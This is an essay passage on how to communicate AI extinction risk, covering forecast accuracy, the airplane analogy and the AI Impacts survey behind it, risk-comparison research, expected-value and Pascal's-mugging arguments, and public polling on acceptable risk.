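There seem to be no experiments on this for AI, only signs that critics keep track of failed predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but radiologists are still at work. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Bolt (2026) cited Hinton's prediction against warnings about AI in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), whose web address refers to the forecasters as "boys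 who cried AI", goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, though it took 39.

These examples show that a missed date gives opponents something to quote. We don't know whether it changes the minds of people who weren't already sceptical. False alarms could do more harm with AI than with tornadoes, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas people in Oklahoma have seen what a tornado does and so have a reason to keep listening after a false alarm.

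### Predicting too late

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd scored predictions from the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

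The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

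By Todd's reckoning, *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, although newspapers treated it as a failed prediction of doomsday. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

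AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. It also marks a prediction as missed whether it was wrong by a few months or decades.

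Forecasters can also lose credibility by predicting a disaster too late. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed people in tornado country and found that those who thought the National Weather Service often missed tornadoes trusted it less, as did those who thought it raised many false alarms. In 2009 an official in Italy reassured the people of L'Aquila about a series of small tremors, and days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people there. A court even convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter, though the scientists won their appeal.

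Forecasters seem to be criticized less for predicting AI milestones too late than for predicting them too early. A date that is too early fails on a particular day, so anyone can easily report the error. When AI appeared to solve a famous problem about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast, the news coverage focused on the solution, not the forecasting error. Forecasting too late a date is also easy to excuse when nearly everyone else did the same. The mistake may still harm the public, since a government that expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to prepare for it in 2027.

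### Ways to state a date

The invented forecaster at the start of this section, who gave 2027 a 15 percent chance, could state the same timeline in at least five ways.

| Wording | If 2027 passes without powerful AI |
|---|---|
| "It will come in 2027" | The forecast was wrong |
| "It could come as soon as 2027" | The forecast was still true |
| "Some time between 2027 and 2033" | Nobody can tell yet |
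| "15 percent by the end of 2027, about 50 percent by the end of 2031" | It fits, but counts slightly against the forecaster |
| "Watch for AI that can replace a company's programmers" | People can check whether that has happened |

A forecast that names a single year is easy to remember, but here it would probably fail. Calling it "the most likely year" is accurate but doesn't help much, as *AI 2027* showed.

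Karl Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that speakers use "can" for the most extreme outcome available, while listeners think that what "can" happen is fairly probable. So when a forecaster says that a catastrophe "could come as soon as" a certain year, the audience might hear the earliest plausible date as the expected one. If they do, they will feel misled when the date passes, and the forecaster will reply, correctly, that nobody promised anything.

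Listeners who hear a range of years need to know how much of the probability it covers. The range from 2027 to 2033 leaves out 40 percent. "Between 2027 and 2195" accurately summarized 80 percent of Kokotajlo's probability for superintelligence, but giving only that range would hide the fact that he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

Giving probabilities for two different years shows both the early risk and the possibility of a long wait. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that when a predicted event doesn't happen, people are more forgiving if the forecast gave a probability than if it was a plain warning. The speaker still has to say which milestone the probabilities refer to. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by a timeline, ranging from the first AI with some particular ability to everyone being dead, and the press has already reported a date for one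 as a date for another.

Signs let people check a forecast before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 at all, but says it would have been better if Anthropic had defined its terms and made predictions for the months before. *AI 2027* did both, so its authors could work out that events were moving at 75 percent of the predicted speed and adjust. Technical signs may be the most reliable kind. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo and found that the technical forecasts had held up but the political ones mostly hadn't. *AI 2027* has the same weakness so far. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

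A test of a forecast should be definite enough for people to tell whether the forecast failed. Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) proposed that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". He suspected that they would otherwise keep saying that AGI was just around the corner. Fixing the date in advance was a good idea, but he admitted that he couldn't define the condition precisely, so in 2028 people will be able to argue about whether it has been met.

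The invented forecaster could combine the last two wordings: "If nobody slows it down, I think there's a 15 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and an even chance by the end of 2031. If AI companies still depend on human programmers at the end of 2029, I'll move the 2031 date back." A speaker who writes such a promise down is more likely to notice mistakes, such as promising to move a date that will already have passed. If there is room for only one date, "an even chance by 2031" is the better choice because it tells people that the year may pass without AGI.

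## The airplane comparison and other familiar risks

Few people can intuitively grasp a 10 percent chance of extinction, so speakers often compare it with a danger their audience already knows. The best-known comparison comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology. They made it in early 2023 in a talk to heads of institutions and large media organizations, released on 24 March as the Center's podcast episode *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In the transcript published by The Singju Post, they told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They then invited listeners to imagine that half the engineers who made a plane had warned of a 10 percent chance that "everybody goes down", and asked, "Would you get on that plane?"

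Harris and Raskin made the same argument that day in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) added that technology companies are "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane".

### The survey behind the argument

The statistic comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a smaller forerunner of the group's 2023 survey. AI Impacts invited about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded (17 percent). One question asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 162 people answered it. Their median was 10 percent, so at least 81 of them gave 10 percent or more, and 62 gave at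 least 20 percent.

Eighty-one people are not half of all AI researchers, and Mathias Sundin disputed the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. But the number is small mainly because AI Impacts gave each wording to only a random share of the respondents, as it did again in 2023. Answers from a random group of 162 give an estimate of the views of all 738 to within about 8 percentage points. It is harder to know whether the 738 resemble the people who didn't reply, but the 2023 survey got almost the same result on this question from four times as many people.

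More seriously, Harris and Raskin mixed up the survey's questions. Their essay attributed the result to "over 700" people and left out the words about losing control. When AI Impacts asked 149 other respondents about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, the median was 5 percent. Grace (2022) called this gap weird, and it appeared again in 2023. Harris and Raskin's talk kept the loss of control but left out disempowerment, so it presented the whole 10 percent as the chance of extinction.

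The most accurate version came in a television interview with Lester Holt, which *Video Link* transcribes. Holt said that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the survey question about five long-run outcomes, where 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave it zero. But Holt left out the question's assumption that machines will outperform human workers at everything. Asked for his own view, Raskin said he didn't know, and went on to the airplane comparison. By May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) described the respondents as researchers that Harris and Raskin "spoke to".

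The comparison changes the claim further. A flight lasts a few hours, whereas the survey set no deadline. The engineers in the story built the plane at the gate, but the researchers were estimating the danger from future systems, and many of them had probably never worked on anything like GPT-4. The comparison also leaves out what the other half of the engineers think. If they all said zero, a passenger who trusted every engineer equally might estimate the risk at about 5 percent. The survey's mean answer for an extremely bad outcome was 14 percent, because some people gave very high figures, so "10 percent" doesn't exaggerate the average.

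In the Boeing version, which Axios used in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger's post, the head of safety applies the one-in-10 chance of catastrophe to the next generation of aircraft instead of the plane at the gate. This fits Hubinger's worry about future AI systems. But a passenger who heard it could sensibly take today's flight and demand that Boeing stop work on the next model.

### Is AI like the plane?

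Set out in steps, the 2023 argument is:

1. Half of the people who build AI see at least a 10 percent chance that it will cause extinction.
2. Almost nobody would board a plane if half its engineers gave it that chance of crashing.
3. Developing AI at the present speed is like boarding that plane.
4. So people should slow down until they can make AI safe.

The first premise is roughly right if "people who build AI" is changed to "AI researchers who answered a survey" and "extinction" is broadened to include permanent disempowerment. The second is hard to dispute, and it would still hold if the engineers had said 0.1 percent, because commercial jets have a fatal accident on fewer than one flight in a million. The argument therefore doesn't depend much on the exact number, and critics would do better to challenge the third premise.

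Aircraft engineers have test flights and crash records, while AI researchers are guessing about machines that nobody has built. Harris and Raskin could reply that the missing records make matters worse. No airline would sell tickets for a kind of plane that nobody had flown, and Harari and colleagues point out that drug companies can't sell a new medicine without rigorous safety checks. This is a good reason to demand tests, but it makes the survey unnecessary, because if an untested plane shouldn't carry passengers, it hardly matters whether its engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 percent or 1 percent.

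Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a version of the Bayesian reply. She argues that every policy already relies on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than an unstated one. She recommends responding to the survey with urgent analysis rather than acting on the exact figures. For the plane, that would mean delaying the flight for an inspection.

Passengers can also avoid the crash by refusing to board, but people who refuse to use AI are no safer from extinction than anyone else. Defenders of the comparison can again reply that this makes matters worse, because the companies are imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it. That is a strong moral point, but it makes "Would you get on that plane?" the wrong question, because the choice belongs mainly to companies and governments. Even if one company holds back, another may expose the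 same people to the risk.

The benefits differ too. A passenger knows what the flight offers, usually a trip they could take another day, whereas AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. People accept large risks for large benefits. Some patients with a deadly cancer, for example, choose a treatment with a one-in-ten chance of killing them. Many AI researchers think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. The 2022 respondents gave an "extremely good" outcome a mean probability of 24 percent, against 14 percent for an extremely bad one. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in University College London's later survey, 54 percent of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 9 percent saw more risks than benefits.

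Harari and colleagues accept that AI could help to defeat cancer, but they write that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter "if the foundation collapses". They could add that humanity, unlike the cancer patient, is not already dying and has not consented to the risk. They are also asking for a slower takeoff, which would delay the benefits without giving them up, but people who would have been cured in the meantime would die.

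Finally, staying on the ground may not be safe either. People could die in a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, or a less careful country could build superintelligence first. Harari and colleagues reply that releasing uncontrolled AI could be the reason the West loses to China. A more general reply is that the ground only has to be safer than the plane. Suppose taking off now has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would halve that chance but add a 1 percent chance that something else kills everyone first. Waiting would then be better, with a total risk of about 6 percent. But if waiting only lets a less careful country build superintelligence first, it could be worse. The disagreement is then about whether a delay would make AI safer, which the plane comparison can't settle.

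A fairer version of the story might go like this: "Engineers are designing a plane that will carry everyone on Earth, including people who don't want to go. Nobody has flown anything like it. In a survey, nearly half of the engineers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance that the journey would end terribly if they finished the plane, and a quarter saw no chance of that. Many of the engineers also think it could take us somewhere wonderful. Should the builders be free to take off as soon as they are ready?" Most people would probably still say no, but they would have to think longer about it.

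### How people react to risk comparisons

Risk communicators argued about such comparisons long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) advised chemical plant managers on how to explain emissions to neighbours, and ranked comparisons from most to least acceptable. The table lists their main types of comparison, with invented equivalents for AI.

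| Rank | Compare the risk with | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a safety standard, or other estimates of it | "I say 10 percent, but many of my colleagues say 1" |
| 2 | The risk of not acting, or of another solution | "20 percent without a treaty, 12 percent with one" |
| 3 | The risk from all sources of the same harm | "AI is most of the total risk of human extinction" |
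| 4 | Its costs or benefits, or another single cause of the same harm | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| 5 | An unrelated risk | "Like a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing" |

The airplane comparison belongs in the manual's bottom rank, "rarely acceptable". Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* explains why. If a manager tells people at a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than their drive there, they take this to mean that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. But the manual deals mostly with companies that want to reassure people, whereas Harris and Raskin wanted to alarm their listeners. They appealed to a caution those listeners already had, which is less insulting.

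The ranking came from its three authors' experience. When Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), four groups of people judged 14 of the manual's own examples, and their judgments did not correlate with the predicted order. Comparisons with unrelated risks did fairly well. Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They admitted that critics of unrelated comparisons might have been mistaken. They also suggested that people had been lenient because the imagined setting was calm and the example came with a disclaimer that it was "only to put the risk in context".

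In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, Johnson (2003) repeated the test with more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a version in which the town was in dispute with the plant. Again the results didn't match the ranking, so a calm setting doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Individuals also differed so much that no single ranking could suit them all. Yet *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003) reports that people in his focus groups did object to comparisons between unlike risks. People may tolerate comparisons in writing that would annoy them at a meeting, but he found little evidence for this. Sandman still holds that the worst comparisons fail, especially with an angry audience.

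A risk comparison can lose its effect once someone rebuts it. Slovic and colleagues asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company whose asbestos was in a school. Every juror read that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. One group learned nothing more, and 54 percent of them found the company guilty. A second group also read that diet drinks, peanut butter and living in a brick house were more dangerous, and only 30 percent found it guilty. A third group read the same list, followed by a critic's objection that it ignored benefits and that most of the other risks were voluntary. In that group 52 percent found the company guilty, nearly as many as in the group that saw no comparison.

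Critics make the same two objections to the airplane argument, so its effect may be just as fragile. When Johnson repeated the experiment, the effects were smaller, and the criticism did less damage if the company's witness had already raised and answered it. Someone who compares AI with a plane could begin by admitting that nobody has crash records for superintelligence. This is an extrapolation, because the jurors saw a comparison meant to reassure them. Johnson also found that people's existing beliefs about risk mattered much more than any comparison.

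### Dread, control and voluntariness

The critic at the asbestos trial was appealing to something people do care about. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews research in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as familiarity, control and whether people chose to face them. Across 30 hazards, people gave the highest risk ratings to those they dreaded and those whose accidents were most likely to be fatal. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end on every quality, seeing it as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. They rated X-rays as much more voluntary and familiar, and dreaded them less, though both involve radiation.

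Superintelligence would presumably score much like nuclear power on these scales. Flying is similar in that passengers have no control once aboard and a crash kills many people at once, but it is familiar and people choose to do it. If Slovic is right, a 10 percent risk that companies impose on everybody should seem worse than a 10 percent risk that a passenger accepts, so the comparison may understate how objectionable people would find the danger from AI. Driving is a poorer match than flying because drivers also feel in control.

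Dread is more than a mistake that better numbers would correct. Slovic and colleagues argue that whether a risk is acceptable does not depend only on the expected number of deaths. Someone can reasonably accept a greater risk on a mountain they chose to climb than from a factory next door.

### Roulette, seat belts, insurance and reactors

Other familiar risks emphasize different parts of the problem.

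| Comparison | What it conveys | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette | A large chance of losing everything | The odds are exact, and the player chooses to play and gains almost nothing |
| Seat belts | Precautions make sense even when a crash is unlikely | A belt costs almost nothing, and statisticians can count the lives it saves |
| House insurance | People pay to guard against a loss they will probably never suffer | It pays out after a fire, but nobody could collect after extinction |
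| Nuclear safety limits | Governments restrict the risks that companies impose on the public | Engineers can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves |

Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a 17 percent chance of death, so it exaggerates a 10 percent estimate and enormously exaggerates a 0.1 percent one. Comparing AI precautions to wearing a seat belt can understate the risk, because a fatal crash on any one trip is very unlikely. The comparison suits someone who thinks extinction is very improbable but worth a small precaution. If a speaker gives extinction a 10 percent chance and wants to halt AI development, the seat belt comparison makes both the danger and the burden of the remedy sound far too small. House insurance also illustrates preparing for an unlikely loss, but a smoke alarm would be a better comparison because it can prevent the loss.

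Nuclear safety limits are the closest comparison to the decision about AI, because a government sets them for people who never agreed to live with the risk. American regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. A 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, or 100 times as high. That ratio understates the difference, because core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core and caused no known deaths. But the ratio is also far less reliable than it looks, because the 10 percent is somebody's opinion, while the regulators' figure is a limit that engineers can check a design against.

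## Arguments that a small chance of extinction is enough

A warning about AI can rest on a small chance of extinction, because extinction would kill so many people that even a small cut in its probability could be worth a great deal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies this argument to a new institute. Jacob Tsimerman announced the institute after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, and giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more than mathematicians can. But Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they save over eight million lives in expectation.

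The calculation multiplies about 8.3 billion people by 0.001 to get about eight million lives saved in expectation. The 0.1 percent has to mean percentage points, as in a cut from 10 to 9.9 percent. Cutting a 10 percent risk by a thousandth of itself would save only 830,000 lives in expectation. The eight million also averages over two outcomes, with a 99.9 percent chance that the work makes no difference to whether humanity survives and a 0.1 percent chance that it saves everyone.

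The result depends on how much somebody can reduce the risk, and only indirectly on how large the risk is. People who put extinction at 1 percent and at 10 percent could both accept Gowers's figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction, but someone who puts it at 0.01 percent could not, because that is more than the whole risk. If the institute has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving the reduction, the expected saving falls to about 8,300 lives. That would still be excellent value for a small institute, unless its work is about as likely to raise the risk as to lower it.

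Larger policies cost more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Benthall objects that AI is far more likely to cause more ordinary losses than human extinction. Extinction can still be the greater expected loss even if it is less likely, but the comparison requires calculating the expected ordinary losses too.

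### Counting people who don't exist yet

Gowers's figure of eight million includes only people alive today. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, that humanity could have at least 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) lives ahead of it. Including those lives multiplies Gowers's figure by more than a million.

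| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, with 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 830 million | 1,000 trillion |
| 1 percentage point | 83 million | 100 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | 10 trillion |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |

If future people count, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth more than Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points is when only people alive today count. But the last column assumes that if humanity survives AI, it will also survive everything else for a very long time. If every later century carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, humanity would last about 100 more centuries on average. At today's population, that would mean roughly a trillion more lives, a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

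Counting future people also requires the moral belief that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist, and many listeners don't hold that belief. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

If only people alive today count, a pandemic that killed 80 percent of humanity would be four-fifths as bad as extinction, so preventing one would matter almost as much as preventing extinction from AI. Counting future people makes extinction far worse, because survivors of the pandemic could rebuild. An argument that includes them is therefore most persuasive to people who already care about the distant future. It may also lead others to think that the case for reducing AI risk depends on trillions of hypothetical people, when a 1 percent risk to everyone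 alive today would be serious enough.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics of such arguments often compare them to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay double tomorrow. Pascal doubts that he will. The mugger replies that a promise to repay 2,000 times the money makes the deal worthwhile even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest. Pascal says the chance of such a large repayment is lower still, so the mugger raises his offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

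In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal calculates the expected value correctly, but anyone who reasons like him will give money to every stranger who promises a large enough reward. The stranger can always raise the reward faster than Pascal lowers the probability of receiving it, and the only evidence for that probability is the stranger's promise.

A 10 percent chance of extinction differs from Pascal's mugging in both probability and stakes. An event with a 10 percent chance is only a little less likely than getting three heads in a row, and the number of people alive is known, so a speaker can't inflate it. A critic who calls a 10 percent warning a mugging presumably thinks the true chance is far lower. The useful reply is to give reasons for the 10 percent figure, because the comparison fails if that figure is right.

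At 1 percent, the speaker can point out that people routinely prepare for dangers this unlikely, such as a flood with a 1 percent chance each year. The calculation still doesn't need to count future generations. A stronger objection here is that 1 percent may be just the smallest number that came to mind rather than an estimate. The speaker needs some reason for choosing it over 0.001 percent.

The charge is mostly fair if the risk of extinction is one in a billion. Removing that risk would save eight living people in expectation, so anyone who wants to spend a fortune on it has to appeal to future generations. It would also be very hard to know whether a precaution reduced such a tiny risk or increased it.

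A tiny probability can be a good reason to act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so small chances add up. Aviation engineers also have failure records to work from, which AI forecasters do not.

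Philosophers have suggested ways to resist Pascal's mugger, such as capping how much any outcome can be worth, or treating a promise as less credible the larger it is. Neither does much to weaken a warning that puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and counts only people alive today. Speakers who believe the chance is 10 percent therefore have little reason to add "and even if it were one in a billion, we should still act". That claim is much harder to defend than the one they need, and hearing it may lead listeners to conclude that the real chance is tiny.

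### How people value very many lives

In expected-value arguments, each additional life is worth the same, but people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives. Psychologists call the failure to respond to numbers scope insensitivity. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotional way would donate about as much to save one panda as to save four. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* discusses a milder form, psychophysical numbing, in which the value people place on saving lives rises more and more slowly as the number of lives increases. If listeners react like this, "ten trillion lives" will sound hardly more important than "eight million".

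People also respond to the proportion of people at risk who are saved. *Pseudoinefficacy* describes a study in which participants judged a programme that saved two lives a year more favourably when only four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. This suggests that a policy which cuts the chance of extinction from AI from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would impress people more than one which cuts it from 10 to 9.9 percent, because it halves the risk, even though both save 8.3 million lives in expectation. This is a guess based on studies of much smaller disasters.

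Schubert and colleagues tested judgments of extinction directly, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It had three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference thought extinction uniquely bad. Other groups answered after reading a changed version of the thought experiment.

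| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder of humanity's possible long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but survival leads to a far better world | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people seem to think about the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity already causes most of the deaths that extinction would. Reminding people about the future changes many answers, but only the utopian version of the reminder produced a majority in both public samples. It described a world without wars, crime or depression, which no one can honestly promise. In a separate survey of Americans by the same researchers, 78 percent called extinction bad, so the table shouldn't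 be read as evidence that people are indifferent to it.

### What chance people would accept

No survey seems to ask the public directly what chance of AI catastrophe they would accept. The closest is about human extinction in general. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction this century would have to be for it to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Their median estimates of the actual chance were 5 and 15 percent, respectively.

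These thresholds don't mean that people accept a 29 percent chance of extinction, because someone can find 5 percent intolerable and still want governments to put hospitals first. The Americans' median answer was that the world should spend 11 percent of its income on reducing the risk, several times what it spends on armed forces. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But another American sample ranked eight issues and, on average, put reducing the risk of extinction behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

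Coleman and colleagues also tested whether the expected-value argument changes minds. They trained some of a group of 568 Americans for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply probabilities by consequences, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, but the training did not significantly change the chance they required (a median of 20 percent, against 22 percent without training) or how they ranked extinction against other issues. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12 to 5 percent.

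In another experiment, some of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk to a city of one million. This lowered the median chance they required for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change their priorities either. The researchers suggest people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Perhaps people were already weighing the stakes in their own way, or perhaps a short exercise isn't enough to change them.

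In the September 2026 Politico poll, respondents chose between pausing AI development and continuing it, without being given a probability. The Express Tribune reports that 48 percent of Americans thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 15 percent of respondents saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

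Companies don't seem to be filling this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one of the developers it assessed had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable. Developers would first need a probability of harm to ask about, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that their safety limits mostly refer to what a model can do instead.

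### Why people who expect extinction rank AI low

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain adds that 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters made AI a priority.

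The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", is too strong, because an issue can matter and still rank third. The poll also came before Jacob Coxon's resignation. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war still led voters' concerns in late October.

One explanation is that people don't mean "likely" literally. A reader of AI Impacts' poll thought the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a 1 in 9 chance of extinction. People's answers also change greatly with the form of the question. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* notes that some Americans name alien invasion or an act of God as a cause of extinction. But inaction doesn't prove that the answers were insincere, because people also neglect dangers they believe in, as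 uninsured homeowners on flood plains do.

Helplessness is a weaker explanation. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92 percent of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Another sample rated governments as the most able to help and ordinary citizens as the least. Feeling powerless as a citizen could explain why a worried person takes no action themselves, but not why they would leave extinction risk off a list of issues for the government. The surveys didn't ask about AI separately, though, and people may feel more helpless about AI.

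Distance in time may explain more of the low priority people give to extinction. The published summary of The Argument's poll gives no time frame for extinction, and Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which most people who expected human extinction thought it was at least 500 years away. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2600 can reasonably vote based on food prices today. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) examined objections to making extinction a global priority, and many people said that other threats were more imminent.

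Many people expect powerful AI itself to arrive soon. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 49 percent of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. Jain and a colleague think the danger will seem theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by asking how likely extinction is within ten years, then asking those who say "likely" what the government could do about it.

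### "Worth it in expectation" or "too high"

A speaker can say that the chance of extinction is too high without multiplying it by the number of lives at stake, as in the airplane argument. Listeners then don't have to value future generations or grasp what eight million expected lives means, but they need some idea of what chance would be low enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, supplies one. The experts judged that several AI risks would still have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 after efforts to reduce them, a level the study calls unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk. Its examples of catastrophe include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a 10 percent chance of extinction would be far worse.

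The simpler message that the risk is "too high" doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. An official choosing between AI safety and pandemic defences needs an estimate of how much each would reduce the danger, and the expected-value argument is better suited to that choice. It also exposes weak proposals, because a speaker has to say how many percentage points of risk a proposal would remove.

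The evidence leans against using the calculation with a general audience. The closest thing to a test, Coleman and colleagues' training, did not raise the priority people gave to extinction. The evidence for "too high" is only indirect. A Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but people could want standards because of scams or lost jobs rather than extinction.

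Either message may also do worse than one about everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. Campaigners can use that result to choose a subject, but it doesn't show how to explain extinction to someone who has asked about it. An experiment could settle this narrower question by giving people the same 1 percent estimate, followed by either "so cutting it by a tenth would save eight million lives on average" or "and that is too high", and asking which laws they would support.

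## Honest hedging and effective warning

A warning short enough for a headline leaves out most of the reasons to doubt it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem in a 1989 interview with the magazine Discover. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified ..." he said, adding that they also had to say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

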